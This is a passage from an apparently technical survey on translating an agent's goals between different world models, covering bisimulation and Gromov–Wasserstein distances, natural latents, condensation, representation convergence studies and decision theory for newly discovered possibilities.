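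This is a *robust* decision process, in which an agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in some set. Pérez proves that for the relevant class of these processes, deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers a computer can check quickly. If the discount factor is fixed, the policy iteration algorithm finds the exact value in polynomial time. Pérez also shows that an algorithm that is fast for every discount factor would settle a long-standing question about parity games, which are played on graphs. That result applies to robust processes in general, so the bisimulation metric could still be easier to compute.

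The table gives computing times for Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

| Grid | States | Pairs of states | Repeated application of the formula | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 625 | 333 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,298 seconds | 314 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 160,000 | stopped after two hours | ran out of memory |

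Policy iteration is much faster, but neither method could handle 400 states on a laptop processor with 32 GB of memory. Tao and colleagues' version helps a little with two models because it compares only states from different models. For two models with 100 states each, that leaves 10,000 pairs instead of 40,000.

### Matching distances inside each model

The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* needs no cost for moving between the models. It takes a distance d_X between the states of one model, a distance d_Y between the states of the other, and a probability distribution over each set of states. A matching u assigns an amount u(x, y) to each pair of states, and its totals must agree with the two distributions. The squared distance is

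min Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where the minimum runs over all matchings and the sum over all choices of x, x′, y and y′. A matching is good if states that are close together in one model correspond to states that are close together in the other.

For example, suppose one model has three equally likely states at 0, 10 and 20 °C, and another describes the same states in kelvins. The internal distances are the same, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the scales are related. If the second model uses degrees Fahrenheit instead, every internal distance is 1.8 times as large and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is about 9.2. The method therefore works without a common set of states, but the distances within each model must be in comparable units.

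*A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (Vayer, 2020) notes that the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is even harder to compute than ordinary transport. Its objective multiplies the amounts in the matching together, so the problem is no longer linear and a search can stop at a local optimum.

### The mirror problem

Two agents start in the middle of a corridor with five cells. The first wants to occupy the left end and the second the right end. Each walks to its goal and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the second agent spends 10% of its discounted time in the middle cell, 9% in the next cell and 81% at the right end. The first agent has the same percentages toward the left end.

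The ordinary Wasserstein distance between these two distributions is 3.42 cells. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero, because reflecting the corridor preserves the distance between every pair of cells. If the agents started at their goals and never moved, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance would be zero wherever the two goals were, since each distribution would occupy a single cell and have no internal distances to compare. Yet each agent fails completely by the other's standard.

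The generalised bisimulation metric avoids this error by comparing actions by name. Suppose one model gives a reward of 1 per step at the right end and the other gives it at the left end. The distance between the right end of the first model and the left end of the second is then 9, out of a possible 10, because moving right keeps the agent on the reward in the first model and moves it off the reward in the second. The lax version can match "right" with "left", so it puts those two ends at distance zero. Only the shared meaning of the actions distinguishes the two goals, and someone has to know that meaning in advance.

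### Imitation by an agent with a different body

The mirror problem also occurs in practice. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to train one simulated robot to imitate another with a different body, given a single demonstration. After each attempt, the algorithm computes the distance between the attempt and the demonstration, divides it among the attempt's steps as penalties, and trains the learner to reduce them.

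Their main theorem covers two environments that are the same up to a distance-preserving change of states and actions, with matching rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. The policy closest to an expert's optimal policy is then a distance-preserving copy of an optimal policy in the learner's environment. That copy may itself be a poor policy, as in the corridor.

In the first test, the learner successfully crossed a mirror image of the expert's maze. The shape of the maze ensured that any distance-preserving copy of an optimal route was also optimal. In another test, a simulated walker imitated a running cheetah and learned to run either forwards or backwards, depending on the random seed. The algorithm could not determine which direction was right, so Fickinger and colleagues suggest running it with several seeds. Someone who knows the goal must then pick the right result.

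They also report that a cart learned to swing up a pole from a pendulum's demonstration, without any reward from its own environment. A later paper, *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023), reports that the method, even after tuning, did not achieve high performance from the imitation reward alone. It notes that one of the original results, a score of about 600 on the pendulum task, came from a learner that was also rewarded for succeeding. It attributes the shortfall to the use of straight-line distances, which suit only rigid changes such as rotations and reflections, and to the demonstration covering only part of what an optimal policy would do.

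One remedy is to base the matching partly on information that the two sides share. Vayer's *Fused Gromov–Wasserstein* distance adds a cost for matching points with different features, and a number between 0 and 1 sets the weight of features relative to internal distances. Whether this helps depends on the feature. Adding the reward doesn't help in the corridor, because reflection matches the rewarded ends of the two models. Adding what the agent sees helps if its sensors can distinguish left from right, as they can in de Blanc's corridor.

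Recent work on robots often starts with shared information of this kind. *UniLatent* (2026) transfers skills between robot arms that take gripper-position commands in the same coordinates. A simulator with models of both robots supplies paired images, so the method doesn't need to infer which images correspond. An agent that has replaced its model of the world may have no simulator that contains both the old model and the new one.

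### Using the distance to rule out a translation

A high Gromov–Wasserstein distance might show that no good translation exists between two goals, although a low one doesn't show that they agree. *TERRA* (Shokri, 2026), a research proposal without experiments, develops this idea for transfer between unrelated domains, such as driving and financial markets. It defines the difference between two state–action pairs within a domain as the gap between their rewards plus the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, then computes the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two domains. Its central inequality is that every translation's mismatch, which combines its worst errors in rewards and transitions, is at least half that distance.

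A designer could use this to stop looking for a translation map if the floor were too high. However, the proof requires a map that preserves distances between states, which excludes any map that merges distinct states. The map must also carry the frequencies of state–action pairs in one domain exactly onto those in the other. Adding a constant to every reward leaves Shokri's distance unchanged, because it depends only on reward differences within a domain, but doubling the rewards changes it.

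*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to transfer beliefs, rather than objectives, between spaces. Its example is a policymaker in a pandemic who doesn't know the network through which a disease spreads but has data on a social network. The method considers every distribution over the unknown space that is close enough to the known distribution, and chooses the decision with the best worst case. The loss from each decision is already defined on the unknown space, so the user has to translate the objectives.

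### Rescaling and shaping across different state spaces

STARC distances ignore positive scaling and potential shaping, but they only compare reward functions defined on the same set of states. The distance of Nyanhongo and colleagues has the same restriction, and their proof that shaping does not affect it assumes a single potential function on a single state space.

*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) compares only the dynamics. It fixes a policy for each process and measures the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions over trajectories. Two trajectories that first differ at step k are 2⁻ᵏ apart, so early differences count most. Looking only N steps ahead changes the measured distance by at most 2⁻ᴺ. The method assumes a one-to-one correspondence between states, so it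 doesn't cover changes of representation that merge or split states.

Banse and colleagues tested the distance on 100 grid worlds that differed from a target only in how often the agent's moves succeeded. When moves succeeded less often than in the target, a smaller distance was associated with a larger head start from transferred learning. When they succeeded more often, transfer always helped, because the best policy was the same in both worlds. They suggest adding a distance between rewards, such as EPIC, but leave this to future work.

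The table compares the measures. Its last column applies each one to the goals of occupying the left and right ends of the corridor.

| Measure | Can the state spaces differ? | Effect of doubling or shaping the rewards | Distance between the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised bisimulation | Yes, with shared actions | Changes it | 9 out of 10 |
| Lax generalised bisimulation | Yes | Changes it | 0 |
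| Gromov–Wasserstein between optimal policies | Yes | None | 0 |
| Cantor–Kantorovich | Only one-to-one | None, if the policies are fixed | 0 under the same policy |
| STARC | No | None | Positive |

Comparing optimal policies by Gromov–Wasserstein distance ignores rescaling and shaping, because neither changes which policies are optimal. But it can't distinguish a goal at one end of a corridor from a goal at the other, so it is not an adequate measure of goals. No published measure appears to compare reward functions on different state spaces, ignore both kinds of harmless change and still tell such goals apart. One may exist, since Zhu and colleagues describe the literature on transport in reinforcement learning as fragmented, with papers in different areas presenting related methods without citing each other.

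Comparing returns instead of states might fill the gap. An agent can interpret the same recorded episodes with both models and compute the correlation between the two sets of returns. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and positive scaling of rewards correspond exactly to adding a constant to the returns from a given starting state and multiplying them by a positive number. Neither operation affects a correlation. The episodes must be long enough for discounting to make the final state's potential negligible. They must also start in the same way, because *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping can reverse preferences between behaviours with different starting distributions. The larger limitation is that the correlation covers only recorded episodes, and two objectives that agree on all of them may differ on what the agent could do next.

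A modeller could also combine the two families of distance. They would standardise each reward function within its own model, using the value of acting at random as STARC's levelling method can, then divide each by its range of possible returns and compute the generalised bisimulation metric between the results. Tao and colleagues' regret bound holds for any two reward functions, so it would hold for these and would limit regret as a share of the new objective's range. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. Discovering a new outcome could also distort the distance. If the new model contained an outcome ten times as good as any in the old one, dividing by the range would shrink all the old differences to about a tenth of their size, and the distance would be positive even if the agent ranked every old outcome as before.

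## When is a valued concept guaranteed to survive in another model?

A search for a translation map returns the best map it can find, even if the new model has no counterpart for the concept the objective depends on. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that guarantee a counterpart.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models both cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements made in two places. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values. Each model explains the observables with its own latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob, and these may be completely different. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A will be a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses. If Alice's model is the old one and the objective depends on Λ_A, this function is the part of the translation map φ that matters.

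### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

For example, rolls of a die with an unknown bias are correlated, because each roll is evidence about the bias. Once the bias is known, one roll provides no information about the next. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate in this way, because latents are meant to explain how observations are related.

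A latent Λ is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch shows the colour.

A *natural latent* is both mediating and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are almost independent given that temperature.

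The first theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, this follows because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

The theorem also holds approximately. Let ε_med be the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which Λ mediates perfectly, and let ε_red be the largest entropy that Λ′ still has when only one observable is known. For two observables,

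H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The second theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ_A is redundant, and therefore natural. The first theorem proves the "if" part. For the "only if" part, X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given either one, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice has her guarantee, Λ_A is a function of every latent Bob could use, so it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

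In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader pointed out that the theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because a constant is also a function of anything Bob might use. This assumption hardly matters for an objective, since the same argument shows that a valued concept is guaranteed to survive in another model exactly when it is redundant, whether or not it also mediates.

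However, the "only if" part is a worst case. Few practical agents would use a raw observation as their only latent, so a concept without the guarantee may still survive in every model anyone would build.

### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

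The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so its mediation error is 0. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias determines the first batch's majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

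A reader showed that this bound can be halved, to 0.058 bits. The proof adds a separate error for each observable, but the first batch determines its own majority, so its error is zero. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, so the tighter bound is fairly close.

Anyone who tracks the bias can work out the likely majority, but the majority gives only a rough estimate of the bias. The majority also leaves about 3 bits of the correlation between the batches unexplained, so although it is redundant, it is not a natural latent.

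The bias has the opposite problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) points out that a second run of the same length doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. One run therefore never captures everything that two would reveal. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem*, a post offering a prize for a proof, suggested keeping only the first binary digit of the bias, because the later digits are mostly noise relative to the flips. An objective that depended on a rounded bias could have a good guarantee of surviving in another model, but it would have none if it depended on the bias to ten decimal places.

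The prize was for proving that whenever a latent that may contain random noise approximately meets the conditions, there is another latent that the observables nearly determine and that meets them about as well. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025 and later found a fatal flaw in it. The page for *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to a new proof from August 2026.

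### How noise limits shared concepts

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows how fragile this condition is. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁ with probability 1 − ε and a new random bit otherwise. The table compares the mutual information of X₁ and X₂ with the information that an observer of X₁ and an observer of X₂ can both extract with certainty, a quantity Gács and Körner defined in 1973.

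| ε | Extractable from either observable | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

With 1% noise, the observables still share almost all their information, but they no longer have an exact natural latent that contains any of it. Real measurements are noisy, so practical applications need the approximate theorem.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how small the errors can be when X₁ and X₂ follow a joint normal distribution. It measures redundancy error by how much the second observable adds to what the first reveals about the latent, a more lenient standard than Wentworth and Lorell's. As the correlation approaches 1, a latent that mediates perfectly has a redundancy error of at least half a bit for each observable. If both kinds of error are allowed, the larger one can't be less than about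 0.21 bits. Neither lower bound applies if the observables are identical, because the latent can then be the observable itself.

### What the missing bits measure

The theorems suggest measuring how well a concept C survives a change of model by H(C | Λ), the entropy remaining in C once the new model's latents Λ are known. It is zero if the new model determines C, and it equals H(C) if the new model contains no information about C. Values in between indicate partial survival, which a test of whether the new model can express C exactly would miss.

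But a small value doesn't mean that little of the objective is lost. Suppose C is whether a safety valve has failed, which happens with probability 0.001. The entropy of C is

0.001 log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

A new model with no information about the valve is therefore missing only 0.011 bits, about a fifth of the redundancy error in the coin example. Now suppose that shutting the plant down costs 1 and running it with a failed valve costs 10,000. An agent that knows the state of the valve shuts the plant down only when the valve has failed, at an average cost of 0.001. Without that information, running the plant costs 10 on average, so the agent does best to keep it shut at a cost of 1, a thousand times its previous average. Multiplying both costs by a million would multiply the added cost by a million and leave the entropy unchanged.

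Entropy can still limit the loss if we know the stakes. The chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact wrongly is at most half its remaining entropy in bits. An agent that acts on its best guess therefore loses on average at most

½ H(C | Λ) × R,

where R is the most that one wrong guess can cost. In the example this is about 57, while an agent that always guessed that the valve was working would lose about 10. The number R has to come from the objective, because nothing in the two models' predictions determines it.

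The same inequality shows that, for yes-or-no concepts, low conditional entropy implies that some function of one variable equals the other with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had cautioned in a footnote that this implication might not hold.

The entropy also depends on how often the valve fails under the distribution that both models share. If the agent adopts a plan that makes failures common, the probability of 0.001 no longer applies, and the new model could be missing up to one bit of information about the valve.

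### When the predictions don't quite agree

Both theorems assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, and let the models differ about everything else. The theorems can therefore apply to the parts of the world where the old model was already right. Classical and quantum physics agree closely about warm gas, so temperature has a good chance of surviving there. They disagree about liquid helium, where the two readings of temperature diverged.

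Near agreement between models may not be enough to guarantee that a concept survives. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gave a counterexample a year before the paper. In it, a communication channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

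The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits they are predicting. For Alice, the whole input is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit, so her concept contains a million bits of information. For Bob, the input and output share almost no information, so a constant is an equally good natural latent, and his concept contains no information.

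Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One argued that a short paper about a decisive experiment could change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, even though it contains few bits compared with the brain. On this view, Alice and Bob should have different concepts because they live in very different worlds, and the mistake is to treat a KL divergence of 50 bits as small. The same reader suggested using a distance that takes interventions into account, as causal abstraction does.

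Wentworth and Lorell agree that KL divergence may be the wrong measure here, but they want to keep it because it fits the rest of information theory. Their partial repair uses a latent made by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent still differ by about a million bits, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the input and output. A general bound exists, but it grows with the number of observables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it "mediocre". When readers raised the issue again in 2025, the pair replied that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids it.

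*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) covers an agent that is unsure which of several models is right and can average their predictions. A latent that stays natural whatever weights the agent gives the models is also natural in each model separately. A designer who can list the models an agent might adopt could use this to check a concept in advance, although the true model may not be on the list.

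### Dividing the observations

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually imagine these as parts of the world that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this.

How the data is divided into observables affects which concepts are natural. If each of 1,000 die rolls is a separate observable, each one gives little information about the die's bias, and the proven error bound also grows with the number of observables. Grouping the same rolls into two batches of 500 makes the bound much smaller, because each batch gives a good estimate of the bias.

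Dividing the measurements differently can remove a concept. Suppose two equally accurate thermometers in a room have jointly normal readings. If X₁ is one reading and X₂ is the other, room temperature is the obvious thing they share. If X₁ is the sum of the readings and X₂ is their difference, the two are independent, and a constant is a natural latent. The second division is less natural to us, but it contains the same information. So the guarantee depends on a choice of representation, although agreeing on how to divide a set of measurements is probably easier than agreeing on a whole ontology.

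### Are the things people value redundant?

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth presents the theory as a way to make progress on the pointers problem, since human values are defined over latent variables. He had earlier pointed out that examining one tree helps predict the others, and redundancy turns this into a testable condition.

Much of what people care about may fail the test. If only one person remembers a promise, there is no second record from which to work it out. Nobody can work out from any observable whether a ghost is happy. In the discussion of the paper, a reader described how the first theorem could be used for alignment. An AI whose latents mediate could make observations, and people could then work out the redundant concept they care about from the AI's latents without seeing the observations. But the reader added that people often care about things that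 ordinary sensors are far from determining. The authors' reply did not dispute this, and warned that such updates were also likely to run into the problem of inexact agreement.

Richer observables can help a valued concept survive. A crime that no camera recorded may still have left physical traces in several places, which makes information about the crime redundant. But the old and new models must then make the same predictions about those traces, which is harder to arrange than agreement about a camera image.

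Even if a valued concept is natural, the theorem doesn't identify the function that translates it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Redundancy makes the function easier to find when data are available, because Alice can compute the concept from X₁ in many recorded cases and see which values of Bob's latent go with it. In the discussion, one of them replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused". They plan to finish the theory of agency first.

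### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that explains everything two or more observables share, but a model of a visual scene needs many concepts, each relevant to only some observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers this case.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains condensation as a way to choose among models that organise the same information differently. Each latent has a list of the observables it contributes to. To score a model on a set of observables, we add up the entropy of every latent that contributes to any of them. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables, and a *perfect condensation* reaches that minimum for every set.

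For example, let A, B₁ and B₂ be independent fair bits, with X₁ = (A, B₁) and X₂ = (A, B₂). The table gives the scores for three ways to organise them.

| Latents | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits in one latent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X₁ as a latent for both observables, B₂ for X₂ only | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A for both, B₁ for X₁ only, B₂ for X₂ only | 2 | 2 | 3 |
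| Minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the third way is perfect, because describing either observable never requires information that is irrelevant to it.

Eisenstat proved that if two models are perfect condensations of the same observables, each concept in one is a function of the corresponding concept in the other. Here a concept is a latent together with every latent that contributes to all the same observables and more. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observable. Perfection also requires something very like redundancy, since each observable must determine every latent that contributes to it and to at least one other observable.

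Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* notes that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that agents already agree about a few given variables. Condensation does, however, derive more concepts from this shared starting point.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an "almost perfect" version that allows small errors. If the latents in both models contribute to clearly different sets of observables, they should correspond one to one. Without that separation, a few latents in one model still determine each latent in the other. That is enough to translate an objective, because a pullback can use several new variables to evaluate an old one.

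Eisenstat illustrates the definition with sums of dice rolls and would like less artificial examples. Visual scenes are harder because concepts overlap in scale. An observer may need to see a particular branch to infer the rough shape of a tree, but the theory works best when the concept of the tree doesn't depend on information about any one branch. Random walks pose a similar problem. Two models can summarise the same walk by recording its position at different moments, and then no position in one model has an exact counterpart in the other.

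### Do trained models share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence on shared concepts is already the default in practice. They argue that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing the words. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret. Their third piece of evidence is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the hypothesis is that models become more alike internally as they grow and improve, because they are all approximating the same statistical structure of the world. Huh and colleagues tested it by checking whether different models place the same pieces of data close together.

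Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute how much these tests show. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores even without real agreement. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the data, which destroys any true correspondence. The correction removed most of the apparent convergence in global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. The inputs' nearest neighbours still matched substantially across models, including between vision and language models, but the distances between those neighbours did not.

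*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that shared architecture accounts for much of the similarity and that training makes models more different. But Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is misleading without correction, so these figures are better evidence against relying on raw scores than for the claim that training makes concepts diverge. The paper also found that agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

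The correction has critics too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the way it handles the best match over many layers can make the global trend disappear, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what models are converging to.

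Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify this and the inputs they use to compare models. If any linear map is allowed and a network has more dimensions than there are test inputs, almost any two networks will match. If distances must be identical, networks of different widths generally won't match.

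Agreement about nearest neighbours is encouraging but indirect evidence that an objective will survive in another model. It is averaged over many inputs, so two models can agree well overall and still differ on the rare cases that decide whether a goal has been met. In the earlier test on medical records, the average similarity for one pair of networks stayed high even though almost none of the matches were correct. Most of these tests also use models of images and text, while an agent plans with a model of what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

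## What should happen to preferences when new possibilities are discovered?

An agent may keep every concept it valued and still have to rank possibilities that its old model did not distinguish. People face this problem when they learn of a new disease or a new kind of investment. Decision theorists have studied what a rational person should believe and prefer after such a discovery, and their results show how far the old preferences determine the answer.

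### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of decisions under uncertainty, imagined a person who makes a single decision, how to live, with every possibility in view. He called this setting the grand world. Real decisions take place in a *small world*, which groups the possibilities into coarse states and treats coarse outcomes as final. Each of those outcomes is a gamble in the grand world, because its value depends on possibilities that the small world doesn't distinguish. In one of Savage's examples, Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible's fragility is worth accepting only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for.

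Treating such a gamble as a definite outcome can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose someone can have a biscuit, worth 1.2, or a ticket that pays an ice cream if tomorrow is hot and nothing if it is cold. They think hot and cold weather equally likely, and an ice cream is worth 2 to them on average. In this small world the ticket is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so they take the biscuit. Now they divide the outcome "ice cream" into an ice cream on a hot day, worth 3, and an ice cream on a cold day, worth 1. The ticket pays only on hot days, so it is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and they should take it. The finer partition reverses the choice without changing the odds or the average value of an ice cream.

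Choices in a small world can also mislead an observer about someone's beliefs. The same person values a ticket for ice cream on a hot day at 1.5 and a ticket for ice cream on a cold day at 0.5. An observer who assumes that an ice cream is always worth 2 will conclude that this person gives hot weather a probability of 75%. As long as ice cream is the only prize, that conclusion fits every choice the person makes. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his postulates of rational preference and still yield the wrong probabilities. He thought this was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he couldn't find a usable test to rule it out.

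### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached values to propositions instead of outcomes. The *desirability* of a proposition measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. For two incompatible propositions A and B, Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes Jeffrey's rule as

Des(A or B) = Des(A)P(A | A or B) + Des(B)P(B | A or B).

The desirability of the whole is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the whole is true. More generally,

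Des(X) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ | X) Des(X and Eᵢ),

where E₁, E₂ and so on are any propositions of which exactly one must be true.

The choice of these propositions does not affect the result. Suppose we split A, one part of X, into A₁ and A₂. By the rule, Des(A) is the average of Des(A₁) and Des(A₂), weighted by P(A₁ | A) and P(A₂ | A). Multiplying these weights by P(A | X) gives P(A₁ | X) and P(A₂ | X), which are the weights the two parts get in the finer sum. The total therefore stays the same.

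Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property *partition invariance* and argues that every reasonable theory of choice needs it, because people only ever face small-world decisions. Savage's formula sums P(S)u(A(S)), the probability of each state S times the utility of act A's outcome in that state. It is guaranteed to be correct only when the outcomes settle everything the person cares about. Jeffrey's rule gives the ticket its correct value of 1.5 even in a coarse model, because it uses the desirability of holding the ticket on a hot day rather than the desirability of an ice cream in general.

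In Savage's theory, a rich enough set of preferences fixes a person's probabilities completely, and their utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Jeffrey's theory gains partition invariance but usually loses this uniqueness. For example, suppose someone thinks two possibilities equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. A theorem of Ethan Bolker's implies that someone who gives them probabilities of 75% and 25% and values them at 1 and −3 can have exactly the same preferences. The probability-weighted average is zero in both cases. Joyce responds by placing separate requirements on beliefs. He also accepts the objection that Jeffrey's theory sometimes recommends acts that are merely evidence of good results and don't cause them, so he keeps the averaging rule as an account of rational desire and leaves the choice of acts to another theory.

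### When one outcome becomes two

The averaging rule determines coarse values from fine ones, but not the reverse. Suppose someone values "rain" at 5, then learns to distinguish warm rain from cold rain and thinks the two equally likely. Any two values that average 5 are consistent with the old one. For example, both kinds could be worth 5, or warm rain could be worth 10 and cold rain 0. The same ambiguity arises in any refinement, where one state splits into several, as when someone who values carbon learns that some of it is carbon-13.

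The difference matters once the person can influence which kind of rain falls, for example by paying 1 to make it warm. If both kinds are worth 5, paying wastes their money. If warm rain is worth 10 and cold rain 0, paying leaves them with 9 instead of an expected 5. The pullback gives each new state the value of the old state it came from, so both kinds get 5. This assignment always satisfies the averaging rule, but the rule doesn't favor it over other assignments that also satisfy it.

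We can measure how wide a range of new values fits the old one. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 10, and the old value of rain is 5. The table shows which values of warm and cold rain fit that old value for different probabilities that rain is warm.

| Probability that rain is warm | Possible values of warm rain | Possible values of cold rain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 90% | 4.4 to 5.6 | 0 to 10 |
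| 99% | 4.95 to 5.05 | 0 to 10 |

The width of each range is the spread among admissible translations for a single new state. It is small for the common case and as large as the scale allows for the rare one, because a rare case hardly affects the average. So the old value gives the least guidance about possibilities that the person used to meet only occasionally, and these may become common if the person starts to act on the new distinction. If values had no upper or lower limit, the spread would be infinite in every row.

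### What reverse Bayesianism preserves

Averaging requires probabilities, and these may also change when someone discovers a new possibility. In standard Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for when the set of possibilities grows instead.

Karni and Vierø build states from acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence expands the set to 3² = 9 states. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, giving 2³ = 8. Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery that an act can have a known consequence that people had thought it couldn't have. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital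 beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever.

In all three cases, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

P₁(s) / P₁(s′) = P₀(s) / P₀(s′),

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. If the discovery splits s and s′, the rule applies to the total probability of the parts of each. Columbus, to use one of their examples with invented numbers, might have given a 50% probability to turning back, 30% to sinking and 20% to reaching India. If he later gave 60% to finding an unknown continent, the others would fall to 20%, 12% and 8%. The rule doesn't determine the figure of 60%. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine the initial probabilities either.

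They derive the rule from an axiom about choices. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, the discovery must not change which one a person prefers. Before the discovery, Columbus would have been indifferent between a prize if he reached India and a 40% chance of the same prize if he turned back, since each bet gave him a 20% chance of winning (0.4 × 50% for the second). Finding a continent pays the same under both bets, so he must remain indifferent. He must therefore still consider turning back 2.5 times as likely as reaching India.

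Another of Karni and Vierø's axioms, *invariant risk preferences*, requires a person to rank all gambles with known odds over the old consequences exactly as before. The old utilities therefore stay the same, apart from the choice of scale, which is an assumption that a measure of goal change would need to test. The axiom excludes a merchant who valued reaching India because he believed it to be the only source of spices, and who values it less after learning of another. A new consequence can have any utility, because no earlier preference involved it. Splitting states doesn't change utilities in this framework, because only consequences have utilities and consequences never split.

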